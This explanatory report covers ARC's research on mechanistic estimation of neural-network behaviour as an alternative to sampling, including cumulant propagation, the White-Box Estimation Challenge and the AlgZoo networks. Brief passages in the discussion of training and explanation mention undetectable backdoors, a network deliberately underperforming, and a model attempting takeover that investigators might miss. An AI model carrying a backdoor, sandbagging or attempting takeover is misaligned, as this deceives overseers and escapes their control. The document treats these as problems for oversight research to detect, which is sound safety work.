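The centre's figure of about three million runs, a million for each condition, gives only a rough estimate of the true probability, 10⁻¹⁸. Each condition occurs once on average, but about three-quarters of the time at least one never occurs, which makes the estimate 0. With 100 million runs per condition, or 300 million in total, the typical error falls to about 17%. Direct sampling would need 3 × 10¹⁹ runs to do as well, about 100 billion times as many.

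The matching sampling principle doesn't require this much accuracy. With a budget of a million runs, it allows a squared error of 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻¹⁸ = 10⁻²⁴, so an estimate of 10⁻¹² would pass, although it is a million times too high, and so would an estimate of 0. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) notes that sampling with N runs is worse than guessing zero when the probability is below 1/N. An estimator therefore has to beat sampling by a wide margin to be useful for rare catastrophes. The centre expects an estimator that matches sampling on all networks to beat it by that much on trained ones, because they have so much structure, but the principle doesn't imply this.

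Sometimes there is little accuracy to gain over a rough estimate. Suppose a circuit takes 100 bits and outputs 0 or 1. A rough calculation from its gates gives an average output of 0.5, but the true average is 0.49. Sampling can detect this difference with about 10,000 runs. The average output of a random function of 100 bits would typically be within 10⁻¹⁵ of 0.5, so the circuit's difference of 0.01 must have a reason.

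The estimator may be wrong because several gates share an input. For (x₁ AND x₂) AND (x₂ AND x₃), a calculation that treats the two brackets as independent gives 1/16, but the true average is 1/8 because x₂ appears in both. Given advice that lists such overlaps, the estimator can correct its answer without running the circuit.

Another possible reason is that only the first 10 bits affect the output. They have 1,024 combinations, and if the output for each were random, the average would typically differ from 0.5 by about 0.016. An average of 0.49 therefore needs no further explanation. The advice is that the other 90 bits don't matter, so the estimator runs the circuit on all 1,024 combinations. If there is time for only some of them, it counts each of the others as 0.5. The table compares the typical errors.

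| Runs | Sampling | Mechanistic estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.125 | 0.016 |
| 128 | 0.044 | 0.015 |
| 512 | 0.022 | 0.011 |
| 1,024 | 0.016 | 0 |

The mechanistic estimate is always better than sampling, but with 512 runs its error is only half as large. Sampling could halve its own error with four times as many runs. Constant factors in running time don't count under the principle, so the centre asks only that the mechanistic estimate match sampling.

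Its researchers had also conjectured that a mechanistic estimate can always do slightly better than sampling. They measured this by cumulative squared error, the sum of the squared errors as the number of runs grows. For sampling, this total is proportional to 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, which grows without limit, while the mechanistic total for the 10-bit circuit is about 0.125. *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators* (Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues, 2026) reports finite totals for several problems, such as estimating how many assignments satisfy a random logical formula, but also reports that an internal OpenAI model found a counterexample to the general conjecture.

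The counterexample counts against Christiano's belief, stated in *Returning to ARC*, that on every problem, mechanistic estimates improve faster than the best empirical method. That belief is stronger than the matching sampling principle, which the counterexample does not affect.

### The case for the principle

The argument for the principle is informal. Hilton describes sampling as a blind search, so anyone who knows a network's structure should be able to choose what to check at least as well. If a mechanistic estimate is worse than sampling, the advice must have left out some of the structure. This reasoning makes the principle hard to refute, because it attributes every failure to incomplete advice.

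Problems without trained weights are a fairer test, because a failure there can't be due to missing advice. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) also states an average-case version of the principle, which concerns random instances of an architecture. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* explains that such instances need no advice because they contain no learned structure to identify. ARC reports that its methods roughly match or beat sampling, up to logarithmic factors, at counting the solutions of random logical formulas. The methods are further behind sampling at estimating the permanents of random matrices of 0s and 1s. These results are encouraging, but the problems were chosen partly because they are tractable.

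### Building the explanation during training

The principle requires that suitable advice exists, but not that anyone can find it. A version that the centre calls "train and explain" adds the second requirement. Let T be a training algorithm that turns a list of random choices s, such as the starting weights and the selection of examples, into the weights T(s). For every T, there should be an explaining algorithm E that receives s and outputs the advice E(s), with a running time at most a constant multiple of T's. The accuracy condition is the same, except that the average is now taken over s as well as c. The original principle is the special case in which T and E have unlimited time, so that T can choose the worst possible weights and E the best possible advice.

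Because E receives the same random choices as T, it can follow every step of training and add to the explanation as structure forms in the weights. This may be necessary, since a finished network could contain a backdoor that nobody can efficiently detect. ARC compares the plan to a proof by induction, where networks with random weights are the base case and the inductive step goes from one stage of training to the next. ARC expects the inductive step to be much harder.

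In a stronger conjecture that they call bold, Wu and colleagues propose that a mechanistic estimate can match any estimation procedure if we know how training or some other process selected the weights. If this is true, we could, for example, estimate how often one chess network beats another by reasoning about the rules and the networks' strategies, without having them play.

If E takes as long as T, explaining a network doubles the cost of producing it, which the centre considers well worth it to avoid a catastrophe. But "at most a constant times as long" could mean a thousand times as long, which no developer of large models could afford. The standard is also an average over training runs, so it would allow a misleading explanation for a run that went wrong in an unusual way, as long as such runs were rare.

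### One estimator for every program

The most general case replaces the network with a universal Turing machine, which can run any program. The weights θ become a program, which the machine runs on c and x for at most a million steps. If the principle holds, a single estimator can handle every such program, given suitable advice.

Solving this case would solve all the others. Any network can be written as a program that consists of its weights and a fixed amount of code, so advice about the program also serves as advice about the network. (A large language model needs far more than a million steps, but the argument works with any limit.)

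If c is the program and there are no weights, the principle is a claim about random programs without advice. Any program might be drawn, so as ε shrinks, the estimator has to become accurate for all of them. It could eventually check every possible input, but it has to do as well as sampling long before that. The centre thinks such an estimator would probably have to search systematically for structure, and calls the claim "arguably bold".

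It also suggests using compression to attack the general case. Call a program compressible if a computer can quickly rebuild it from a much shorter version. Suppose an estimator worked without advice on every program that isn't compressible. For a compressible program, the advice could be the shortest such version, which the estimator would analyse instead. This works only if every structure that would mislead the estimator also makes the program compressible. Nobody has shown this, or that an explaining algorithm could find the compressed version during training.

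### Advice that nobody can check

None of these versions requires the estimator to check that its advice is true. The centre considered requiring this but prefers not to. Its main example against the requirement is a training algorithm that tries many random settings of the weights and keeps one whose average output is unusually high by luck. An explaining algorithm with access to this search could report the high average but couldn't give a short proof of it.

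Suppose that 100 bits of weights select one of 2¹⁰⁰ random functions, each of which maps 20 bits to 0 or 1, and that somebody chooses the function whose average output is furthest from 0.5. A typical function's average differs from 0.5 by about 0.0005, but the chosen function's average differs by about 0.0056. Sampling reaches an error of 0.0056 after about 8,000 runs and half that after about 32,000. An estimator that accepts only advice it can check has to count every unchecked input as 0.5, so to halve its error it must run about half of the million possible inputs.

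The centre concludes that if advice had to be verifiable, the estimator would need |θ| times as much running time, where |θ| is the size of the weights. This would be infeasible for a network with a trillion weights.

Unverifiable advice avoids this problem, but it comes close to the flaw in the first version, because a statement like "This function's average is far above 0.5" nearly gives the answer. The centre allows advice to report an oddity if the selection of the weights produced it, but not if it arose by accident, so whether a statement is acceptable depends on the history of the weights. Where the weights have no history, the centre's post allows even the claim that an all-knowing oracle chose them to be as misleading as possible.

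For the "train and explain" version, the centre argues that nobody needs to check individual explanations, because a solution comes with a guarantee that the estimates are accurate on average. This is convincing if the guarantee is a proof. If developers trusted an explaining algorithm only because it had done well in experiments, they would probably not notice an explanation that was wrong about a one-in-a-billion failure, because the experiments would themselves rely on sampling. Compact proofs don't have this weakness, because a false explanation can only make the proven bound worse.

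### Prediction and understanding

The principle also suggests a definition of explanation. Hilton describes an explanation as a formal object that lets an algorithm make accurate deductive estimates, and says it is an explanation only in that sense. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also require an explanation to trace real causes inside the model. Some advice would probably meet the causal requirement, such as a list of the correlations between neurons that matter most for the output. But advice could also satisfy the principle even if no person could connect it with anything in the network.

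A reader of *Returning to ARC* asked what a successful explanation of a chess network would look like. Christiano replied that it should predict how often the network wins from a given position, with less computation than playing the games would take. If the network sometimes decided not to play well, the estimator would give a lower probability of winning in those games, but it would never report that the network wasn't "trying". The estimator might also give the rules of chess if asked a precise enough question, but it would not explain them to a person.

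Christiano would look for an attempted takeover in the same way, by estimating the probability that an investigation would find something badly wrong. He expects this probability to jump when a model starts trying to take over. He concedes that it would not jump if investigators would fail to notice the takeover, and says this case needs further philosophical work.

Another commenter objects that a complete account of a model's computation doesn't determine which distinctions matter to people. The same action can be helpful or manipulative depending on what somebody wanted. Christiano's examples partly support this objection, because each starts with a person who has chosen a precise question. Someone who understood the network might notice a danger nobody had thought to ask about, which an accurate estimator would not necessarily reveal.

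## Networks with random weights

Every network starts training with random weights, so a method that fails on random networks is unlikely to work on trained ones. Methods for random networks also need no advice. The Alignment Research Center therefore began by trying to match sampling on these networks and on some even simpler random problems.

### Simpler random problems

The first problem was to estimate the probability that a random vector x has a dot product of at least 0 with each of k other random vectors, v₁ to v_k. The dot product multiplies the matching coordinates of two vectors and adds the results. Each condition holds for half of all possible x, a region called a half-space. The probability that all k conditions hold is also the probability that k ReLU neurons with random weights are all active at once.

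If the conditions were independent, the probability would be 1/2ᵏ, but two conditions are independent only if their vectors are perpendicular. If v₁ and v₂ have length 1 and their dot product is ρ, both conditions hold with probability 1/4 + arcsin(ρ)/2π. Simple formulas like this run out after a few vectors, so the centre approximates each condition with a polynomial. If every coordinate of x follows the standard bell curve, the closest polynomial of degree 1 to the first condition is

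1/2 + (v₁·x)/√(2π).

Multiplying this by the second condition and averaging gives the estimate 1/4 + ρ/(2π). For two random vectors in 100 dimensions, the magnitude of ρ is typically about 0.1. At ρ = 0.1, the estimate is 0.26592 and the exact answer is 0.26594, while assuming independence gives 0.25.

With more vectors, the method multiplies the polynomial by the next condition, replaces the product with the closest polynomial of low degree, and repeats. It then calculates the final polynomial's average exactly. A higher degree gives a better estimate but takes longer. The centre found a way to do this in about the time sampling would take to reach the same accuracy.

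The Alignment Research Center uses a similar method for random logical formulas, which consist of clauses such as "x₁ or x₂ or not x₃". Each such clause is true for 7/8 of all assignments of true and false. If 50 clauses on 20 variables were independent, about 1,300 of the roughly one million possible assignments would satisfy all of them. The estimate needs many small corrections because clauses share variables. For example, if one clause contains x₁ and another contains "not x₁", no assignment makes both false, so both are true for 75% of assignments instead of the 77% expected if they were independent.

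In 2025 the centre also listed the permanents of random matrices of 1s and −1s among its successes, but it has since described that case as trivial. The permanent of a 10 × 10 matrix is the sum of about 3.6 million products, any two of which are uncorrelated, so their average is typically only about 0.0005 in size. Estimating this average from a thousand sampled products typically gives an error of 0.03. Guessing 0 without looking at the matrix is therefore much more accurate. The centre now studies matrices of 0s and 1s.

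### Following distributions through a network

Wu and colleagues extended this approach to whole networks in their 2026 paper on wide random MLPs. Their networks have n inputs, L hidden layers of n neurons each, and n outputs, with no biases. They draw each weight from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 2/n, which keeps activations at about the same size from layer to layer. The task is to estimate each output's average over random inputs. By symmetry, this average would be 0 across all random networks, but it is usually different for a particular network, so the estimator must use that network's weights.

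The method, cumulant propagation, carries averages, covariances and higher-order cumulants from layer to layer. It suits wide random networks because each neuron adds up many small, nearly unrelated contributions, so its input almost follows a bell curve. Higher-order cumulants measure departures from a bell curve, and they shrink as the network gets wider.

At each ReLU, the method uses only the first terms of a series. For two neurons whose inputs have averages of 0, variances of 1 and a covariance of ρ, the covariance of their outputs is

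ρ/4 + ρ²/4π + …

In a layer of 256 neurons, ρ is typically about 0.06 for two different neurons, and the first term alone is within 2% of the right answer. For a neuron's variance, which is its covariance with itself, ρ is 1 and the first term is 27% too small. Widening the network would not reduce this error. Wu and colleagues therefore calculate variances from the full bell-curve formula, and they treat higher-order cumulants that repeat a neuron in a similar way. Without this and one further adjustment, the method's error stopped falling as networks got wider, and the method no longer matched sampling.

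### Why it is faster than sampling

If the method tracks cumulants up to order K, its squared error is roughly proportional to 1/nᴷ. There are about nᴷ such cumulants, and passing them through a weight matrix takes about nᴷ⁺¹ operations. Sampling takes 1/ε² runs to reach a squared error of ε², at about n² operations per run, or about n²/ε² operations in total.

Suppose the network is 1,000 neurons wide and we want a squared error of one millionth. If we ignore constant factors and the number of layers, sampling takes a million runs of a million operations each, or 10¹² operations. Tracking averages and covariances (K = 2) takes about 10⁹ operations, a thousand times fewer.

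This example is favourable because the desired error is exactly 1/n². Since K must be a whole number, the method often has to be more accurate than necessary, which can multiply the running time by up to another factor of n. Wu and colleagues offset this by storing cumulants of order 3 and above more compactly. They prove that if ε² is at most about 1/n², the time then grows no faster than n/ε², compared with n²/ε² for sampling.

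The theorem applies to networks of a fixed depth and guarantees the method's advantage only when the network is wide enough. The proof also requires the nonlinear functions to be polynomials, which excludes ReLU, though Wu and colleagues believe they could extend the proof.

They tested the method on ReLU networks with 256 neurons per layer, using the average output over about 17 billion random inputs as the right answer. With four hidden layers, the best versions of the method were more accurate than sampling for amounts of computation spanning seven orders of magnitude. In some cases, these versions reached the same error as sampling with less than a hundredth of the operations. With two hidden layers, the advantage was about a thousandfold. A standard improvement on sampling, which spreads the inputs more evenly than random sampling does, gained at most about a factor of 10. Results were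 similar for networks with GELU and tanh, two other common nonlinear functions.

These comparisons are based on operation counts. When compared by running time, the method often does worse than sampling, which Wu and colleagues attribute mainly to unoptimised code. It also does badly on narrow networks, where tracking more cumulants can increase the error.

### Rare events and training

Wu and colleagues tested rare events separately, because a method that matches sampling on averages may still estimate them poorly. They replaced the last ReLU with a detector that outputs 1 if a neuron's input exceeds 3 and 0 otherwise, so the average output is the probability that the input exceeds 3. With a compute budget equal to 5,695 runs of the network, the method estimated probabilities of about two in a million with a typical error below 30%. Sampling with the same budget would almost always find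 no such event, and would need about six million runs to be as accurate.

Most of the benefit came from third-order cumulants. Fitting a bell curve to the neuron's input and estimating the third-order cumulants by sampling were both less accurate. The method beat every alternative for probabilities nearly as low as one in 57 million. Below that, no method was much more accurate than guessing zero.

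This is the most encouraging result for safety, because the centre wants to estimate how likely rare catastrophes are. But the rare event here is only an unusually high value of a quantity that nearly follows a bell curve. A trained network might fail because of a specific mechanism that is almost always inactive, and the first few cumulants may contain no information about that mechanism.

Wu and colleagues also used the estimate to train a network. They took a random network with 16 neurons per layer and trained one with eight to imitate it. For an output A of the first network and the matching output B of the second, the average squared difference is

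E[(A − B)²] = (E[A] − E[B])² + Var(A) + Var(B) − 2·Cov(A, B).

Cumulant propagation estimates every term on the right if we treat the two networks as one larger network with a shared input. Gradient descent can then lower the estimate without running either network on any examples.

The smaller network learned, but slightly less efficiently than with ordinary training. One likely reason is that the guarantees apply only to random weights, and training makes the weights less random. Another is that the estimate's errors are systematic. Sampling errors differ at each step and partly cancel over time, whereas the estimate can repeatedly push the weights in the same wrong direction.

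ARC hopes that this kind of training could eventually prevent dangerous failures that are too rare to occur in the training examples. Ordinary gradient descent does not penalize such failures, but a good estimate could still show that they are possible. The experiment shows that such training can work on a tiny network, but it did not include any rare events.

### The estimation challenge

The method's advantage disappears in deep networks. With eight hidden layers of 256 neurons, it began to do worse than sampling when it tracked cumulants up to order 4. Wu and colleagues conjecture that its squared error, as a multiple of the variance of a single run, is at most

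c_K·(L/n)ᴷ,

where c_K is a constant that depends only on K. For K = 3, doubling the depth would multiply this limit by eight, and the network would have to be twice as wide to compensate. Sampling's error, measured in the same way, doesn't depend on depth.

In 2026 the centre invited others to improve on this by starting a public contest, the White-Box Estimation Challenge. Contestants submit a program that reads the weights of a random ReLU network and estimates the average activation of each neuron in the last layer. *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* allowed any method, including sampling, but predicted that the best possible algorithms would avoid sampling entirely. AIcrowd, which hosts the contest, calculates a score, where lower is better, by multiplying the squared error by the share of the computing budget used. Any share below half counts as half.

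In Phase 1 the networks had 32 layers of 256 neurons, and the budget was enough for about 65,000 ordinary runs. AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* (2026) reports that the best methods "tended to be based on variations of sampling".

*A Technique Census of Phase 1* (jamesrahenry, 2026) gives more detail by summarising the contestants' own write-ups. Its author, also a contestant, had help from a language model. The write-ups cover only part of the field. A contestant called amalgonim counted 864 submissions that scored better than their own, nearly all of them undocumented. The organisers also removed the two lowest scores on the public leaderboard, which no published technique could explain.

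Several of the strongest published methods run the network on carefully chosen inputs. Without biases, doubling the input of a ReLU network doubles its output, so contestants could average exactly over the input's length and only had to sample its direction. They used 129 sets of 256 perpendicular directions and their opposites, 66,048 directions in total. The contestant kaileh57 calculated that the expected squared error is a third lower than with the same number of random directions in opposite pairs. The contestant also proved that, for infinitely wide networks, almost no other fixed choice of that many directions could do noticeably better.

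These methods use little or no randomness, but they still count as sampling in the centre's sense because they infer the average from outputs without explaining it. Some entries combined the two approaches. Team Puffi estimated the average activations of layer 9 from the weights, compared them with those in its sample, and used the difference to correct the final result. This lowered its squared error by 18%.

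A competition of less than two months is too short to rule out a mechanistic method that matches sampling on these networks. But the centre had expected mechanistic methods to win, and it can't attribute the result to missing advice, as it could for a trained network.

### Why errors grow with depth

Each layer adds a small error because the method drops some of the cumulants. The contestant hyojun_kwon found that later layers neither shrink nor magnify errors in the averages, so these errors accumulate.

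Errors from early layers reach the output at nearly full size. If the estimated average of a ReLU neuron's input is slightly wrong, the error in its average output is that error multiplied by the share of the time the neuron is active. Deep in a random network, most neurons are almost always on or almost always off, so about half pass on nearly all of the error and the rest pass on almost none. The next layer's weights make up for this loss because their variance is 2/n instead of 1/n.

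An experiment by the contestant trim_qewas suggests that these inherited errors are the main problem. They replaced the estimated averages and covariances with the true ones at every layer, which gave a score of 5.5 × 10⁻⁸. According to amalgonim, methods that had to estimate the averages and covariances could do no better than about 9 × 10⁻⁷. Team Puffi's sampling-based entry scored 9.1 × 10⁻⁸, so a description limited to averages and covariances would have beaten that entry if it had stayed accurate through 32 layers.

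Tracking more cumulants helps less in deeper networks. *A technique census of Phase 1* cites hyojun_kwon's finding that the gain from the centre's third-order method fell from a factor of 46 with four layers to 1.3 with 32. Team SOX found that neurons close to switching on or off tend to switch together, more so in later layers. A method that treats the neurons separately does not account for this.

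Meanwhile, sampling becomes easier, because a deep random ReLU network responds to almost all inputs in nearly the same way, as Dunbar and Aaronson's formula for correlations implies. In the contest's networks, the average squared activation is about 1, but the contestant qi_zhang5 put the variance of a single run at only about 0.04. A few runs therefore estimate the average well, and an estimate made from the weights has to be extremely accurate to match them.

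Mechanistic methods have made some progress. Team Puffi summarised each layer's fourth-order cumulants with at most four patterns instead of tracking them all. According to jamesrahenry, this reduced the error at layer 32 of fresh networks by 77% compared with the centre's third-order method. It also beat the fourth-order method with about 1/200 of the compute. The error was still about eight times that of sampling with well-chosen directions.

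### The second phase

For Phase 2, the organisers made the networks wider and shallower to give methods like cumulant propagation a better chance. Wu and colleagues' conjectured formula shows how much this could matter. The table leaves out the unknown constant c₃ and gives squared errors as multiples of the variance of a single run.

| | Phase 1 | Phase 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons per layer (n) | 256 | 1,024 |
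| Layers (L) | 32 | 16 |
| Third-order cumulant propagation, (L/n)³ | 1/512 | 1/262,144 |
| Plain sampling with the whole budget | about 1/65,000 | about 1/65,000 |

If c₃ is close to 1, sampling should win easily in Phase 1, while third-order propagation could win in Phase 2. But according to Wu and colleagues' operation counts, their third-order method would need about four times the Phase 2 budget, so contestants had to find a version that needed less computation.

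Phase 2 closed on 17 October 2026, and the winners were due to be announced on 15 November. AIcrowd does not seem to have announced the winners of either phase by early December, so it is unclear whether mechanistic methods did better on the wider networks. Even if they did, the problem of depth would remain. Wu and colleagues believe that a mechanistic method can be found whose error doesn't grow with depth, but nobody has yet shown how to match sampling when the number of layers grows along with the width.

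### Networks that reuse their weights

The Alignment Research Center expects random recurrent networks to be much harder than random MLPs. Each layer of a random MLP has new random weights, so the activations entering a layer are independent of that layer's weights. A recurrent network reuses the same weights at every step, so after the first step the activations depend on them and the presumption of independence fails.

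A signal that passes from a neuron back to itself twice is multiplied by a weight at each step. If each step had its own random weight, the product w·w′ would be positive as often as negative and average 0. When the network reuses the weight, the product is w², which is never negative. Effects that would cancel in an MLP can therefore reinforce each other.

Reusing weights also allows structure to persist from one step to the next. A group of neurons can keep one another active to store a value, or cycle through a sequence of states. Recurrent networks are Turing-complete, so with suitable weights they can run any program. The centre thinks interesting structure is far more likely to arise by chance in a random recurrent network than in a random MLP, and the estimator would have to detect it without advice. A recurrent network that runs for a thousand steps is equivalent to an MLP with a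 thousand identical layers, so errors could accumulate over many layers.

The centre considers the problem important because its idea of using compression as advice depends on an estimator that needs no advice for incompressible programs. Random recurrent networks would be a natural test because they can in principle implement any computation but have not been trained to perform any particular one.

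## Trained networks with 10 to 432 parameters

A mechanistic method that worked on every random network would still have to deal with the structure that training adds. Researchers can study that structure in networks so small that all their parameters fit on a page. The Alignment Research Center's *AlgZoo* (January 2026) is a collection of recurrent networks and transformers with between 8 and 1,408 parameters, each trained on a simple algorithmic task. The centre thinks it more or less fully understands one with 32 parameters, but it has not managed to explain another with 432 despite substantial effort.

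The Alignment Research Center argues that the field has spent too little effort on fully explaining slightly complicated networks, compared with partly explaining enormous ones. Large language models can easily do the AlgZoo tasks, so anyone who hopes to explain a large language model completely should first be able to explain the AlgZoo networks. There are some precedents for this kind of work, such as the research on modular addition. Gabriel Wu wrote a heuristic argument, instead of a proof, for the transformers that find the largest of four numbers. The centre reports that the resulting estimates are much closer to the true accuracy than the proven bounds are.

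The AlgZoo networks that the centre has studied longest read a sequence of numbers and give the position of the second-largest. For 3, 7, 4, 1 the answer is position 3, which holds the 4. A network with d neurons reads the n numbers x₁ to xₙ one at a time:

h₀ = 0

hₜ = ReLU(W·hₜ₋₁ + u·xₜ)

scores = V·hₙ

Here hₜ is the list of the neurons' activations after the network has read t numbers. The weights W carry activations from one step to the next, u feeds in each new number, and V turns the final activations into one score for each position. The network's answer is the position with the highest score. In the tests, each number is drawn independently from the standard normal distribution.

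| Neurons | Numbers in the sequence | Weights | Accuracy after training | Accuracy of a network built by hand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 10 | 99.99% | 100% |
| 4 | 3 | 32 | 98.5% | 99.99% |
| 16 | 10 | 432 | 95.3% | 99% (with 22 neurons) |

### Two neurons and two numbers

When there are only two numbers, the second-largest is the smaller one. The centre's hand-built network has two neurons, A and B, which compute

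A₁ = ReLU(x₁), B₁ = ReLU(−x₁)

A₂ = ReLU(x₂ − A₁ + B₁), B₂ = ReLU(−x₂ + A₁ − B₁).

The scores are A₂ − B₂ for position 1 and B₂ − A₂ for position 2. Since A₁ − B₁ always equals x₁, A₂ is ReLU(x₂ − x₁) and B₂ is ReLU(x₁ − x₂). For the numbers 3 and 5, the scores are 2 and −2, so the network correctly picks position 1.

The trained network's weights have the same signs but less tidy sizes. We can rescale each neuron, without changing any output, so that the weights in u are exactly 1 and −1. Each neuron then connects to itself with a weight between −1 and 0 and to the other neuron with a weight of at least 1. For example, suppose these weights are −0.5 and 1.5 and the output weights are still 1 and −1. Let D be the score for position 2 minus the score for position 1. D should be positive when x₁ is larger and negative when x₂ is larger. The formula for D depends on which neurons are active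 at the second step, and this divides the possible inputs into six regions.

| x₁ | x₂ | Active neurons | D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | Below 0.5x₁ | B | 3x₁ − 2x₂ |
| Positive | Between 0.5x₁ and 1.5x₁ | A and B | 4x₁ − 4x₂ |
| Positive | Above 1.5x₁ | A | x₁ − 2x₂ |
| Negative | Below 1.5x₁ | B | x₁ − 2x₂ |
| Negative | Between 1.5x₁ and 0.5x₁ | A and B | 4x₁ − 4x₂ |
| Negative | Above 0.5x₁ | A | 3x₁ − 2x₂ |

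When only one neuron is active, the answer is always right. B is active alone only when x₁ is larger, and it then makes D positive. A is active alone only when x₂ is larger, and it then makes D negative. When both are active, the answer is always right only if x₁ and x₂ have equal coefficients. The coefficients are equal in this example, but in the trained network they differ by about one part in 2,048 (2¹¹).

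The error rate follows from this difference. If D were 4x₁ − 4.002x₂, the network would be wrong whenever x₂ was between 0.9995x₁ and x₁. On a graph of x₁ against x₂, these inputs form two thin wedges, each with an angle of about 1/4,096 of a radian. Two independent draws from a bell curve are equally likely to point in any direction on the graph, and a full turn is 2π radians, so the error rate is

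2 × (1/4,096) / 2π = 1/(2π × 2,048) ≈ 1/13,000.

This is very close to the rate the Alignment Research Center measured. The estimate takes a few arithmetic operations, whereas you would have to run the network 13,000 times, on average, to see one mistake.

### Surprise accounting

To decide whether such an analysis amounts to full understanding, the centre uses surprise accounting, which scores an explanation in bits:

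total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise given the explanation.

The surprise of the explanation counts the checks that had to turn out a particular way for the explanation to work. A check that was equally likely to go either way adds one bit. The surprise given the explanation measures how unlikely the behaviour still is to someone who accepts the explanation.

The Alignment Research Center illustrates the score with a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates that has eight true-or-false inputs and outputs "true" for all 256 input combinations. The circuit's two halves look random, and a final gate combines their outputs. Each row of the table adds an observation to those in the row above.

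| Observation | Surprise of the explanation | Surprise given the explanation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The final gate is an OR, not an AND | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| The NOT gates in the two halves follow a matching pattern | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Each AND in one half matches an OR in the other | 23 | 0 | 23 |

An OR gate outputs "true" for three-quarters of random inputs, so after the first observation each of the 256 results carries a surprise of log₂(1/0.75), or about 0.415 bits. The pattern of NOT gates barely improves the total by itself. But combined with the pattern of ANDs and ORs, it shows that one half of the circuit is the exact negation of the other, so the OR of the two halves is always true.

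No better explanation should exist, because whoever built the circuit chose one half at random and derived the rest from it, which fixed 23 choices. The centre counts an explanation as full understanding when its total surprise is as low as the number of bits of selection that produced the behaviour. By this standard, a lookup table can fully explain a network that has only memorised its answers.

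The count for the network with ten weights is:

- 10 bits for the signs of the weights;
- 4 bits for whether each weight in W is larger or smaller than 1 in size;
- 4 bits for which coefficient is larger in each of the four regions with one active neuron;
- 22 bits for the near-equality of the coefficients in the other two regions, at 11 bits each.

The total is 40 bits, and almost no surprise remains because the estimate is nearly exact. (The count could be a little lower. The third item follows from the sizes in the second, so 36 bits are enough.)

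The Alignment Research Center considers it plausible that training did about 40 bits of selection, since it probably had to push the coefficients in the middle regions towards equality. But nobody has measured that number, so the claim of full understanding depends on a judgement. The score also depends on how likely the alternatives were before training. For example, the sign of a weight counts as one bit only if positive and negative were equally likely, and there is no agreed way to determine such probabilities for a trained network.

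### Too many regions to check

This analysis works through the regions almost one by one, which would be impractical for longer sequences. If each additional number in the sequence tripled the count of regions, as the second does here, even a two-neuron network would have about 39,000 regions for sequences of ten numbers. One bit of surprise per region would far exceed the 832 bits needed to store that network's 26 weights at 32 bits each. Training cannot select for more bits than the weights can store, so the explanation would be much longer than the standard allows. It would also take too much computation to compete with sampling.

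For this reason, the centre also used approximate symmetries for the network with 32 weights, which takes three numbers as input. These symmetries let one check stand for several. In the example above, reversing the signs of x₁ and x₂ swaps the roles of A and B and reverses the sign of D, so checking three of the six regions settles the other three. In a trained network such symmetries are inexact, and treating them as exact saves work but adds error.

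The centre produced two estimates of the accuracy, which use different symmetries and need different amounts of computation. An estimate for one network could be close by luck, so the researchers added random noise to the weights and averaged the squared error over many noisy versions. By this measure, the estimates roughly matched sampling. The researchers say only that they have "more-or-less" reached full understanding.

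### Sixteen neurons and ten numbers

With 16 neurons, the centre looked for features instead. Neurons 2 and 4 receive almost nothing from the other 14. When the network reads a new number x, they change approximately as follows:

new neuron 2 = neuron 2 + neuron 4

new neuron 4 = ReLU(x − neuron 2 − neuron 4).

Neurons 2 and 4 together track the running maximum, which is the largest number so far (or zero, if every number so far is negative). Neuron 4 holds the amount by which the latest number exceeds the previous maximum. Neuron 2 adds this amount to its own value one step later, so it always holds the previous maximum.

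Three more neurons build on these two:

new neuron 7 = ReLU(neuron 2 + neuron 4 − x)

new neuron 6 = ReLU(neuron 2 − x)

new neuron 1 = ReLU(neuron 2 + neuron 4 + neuron 6 − neuron 7 − x).

Neuron 2 is one number behind, so neuron 6 compares the new number with a maximum that leaves out the previous number. Neuron 1 does the same with the number before that. The table shows the result for the sequence 3, 7, 4, 1.

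| Neuron | What it holds | Value after 3, 7, 4, 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Largest number before the latest | 7 |
| 4 | Amount by which the latest number raised the maximum | 0 |
| 7 | Largest number, minus the latest | 6 |
| 6 | Largest number if we leave out the 4, minus the latest | 6 |
| 1 | Largest number if we leave out the 7, minus the latest | 3 |

Adding the latest number, 1, to the last three values gives 7, 7 and 4. Leaving out the 4 doesn't change the maximum, but leaving out the 7 lowers it to 4. A leave-one-out maximum falls only when the largest number is left out, and it then equals the second-largest. The zero in the running maximum affects this only if fewer than two of the ten numbers are positive, which happens in about 1% of sequences.

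The researchers extended the idea to a network with 22 neurons that computes all ten leave-one-out maxima and is right 99% of the time. This network is better than the trained one but doesn't explain it, because most of the trained network's neurons have no known counterpart in the 22-neuron network. Most of the 11 neurons outside the group above also have many strong connections, which makes them harder to analyse. The formulas are approximate, and their errors matter more for the more complicated neurons.

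The centre's main complaint about its own account is that it doesn't lead to an adequate estimate of the network's accuracy. Without knowing the weights, one could guess 10% because there are ten positions, but this guess is useless even though it is mechanistic. Sampling reaches a typical error of 0.2 percentage points after 10,000 runs of about 3,000 multiplications each. To match sampling, a mechanistic method would have to be as accurate with about 30 million multiplications. The centre would consider such a method a major research breakthrough.

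It challenges other researchers to find such a method, which must match sampling on average over noisy versions of the network, or preferably over networks trained from different random starts. A good method should also work on the five other networks of the same design in AlgZoo.

### What readers found

Several readers of the post took up the challenge. One studied neurons 1, 6, 7 and 8 and found that the signal each of them receives from the previous step is close to

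a·M + b·max(S, 0),

where M is the largest number so far and S the second-largest. The coefficients a and b differ between neurons and depend on how long ago M appeared. The formula accounts for 99% of the variation in these signals, though only about 95% for some groups of inputs. But the reader only partly understood how the weights produce this pattern, and had not studied ten of the other neurons or worked out how the network keeps track of the second-largest number's position.

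Martin Keane analysed the whole network. Switching off almost any neuron greatly reduced its accuracy, so the densely connected neurons are not just noise. The activations follow a spiral as the network reads the sequence, and the output weights convert the angle along the spiral into a position. The network must still distinguish two similar cases, one where the largest number comes before the second-largest and one where it comes after. It does this with a correction, about a quarter as large as the main signal, that favours the later position in one case and the earlier position in the other.

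Hilton asked Keane whether this argument could become a mechanistic estimate of the network's accuracy. Keane would have to deduce the correlations from the weights, not just observe them, but Hilton thought the analysis was getting close to such an estimate.

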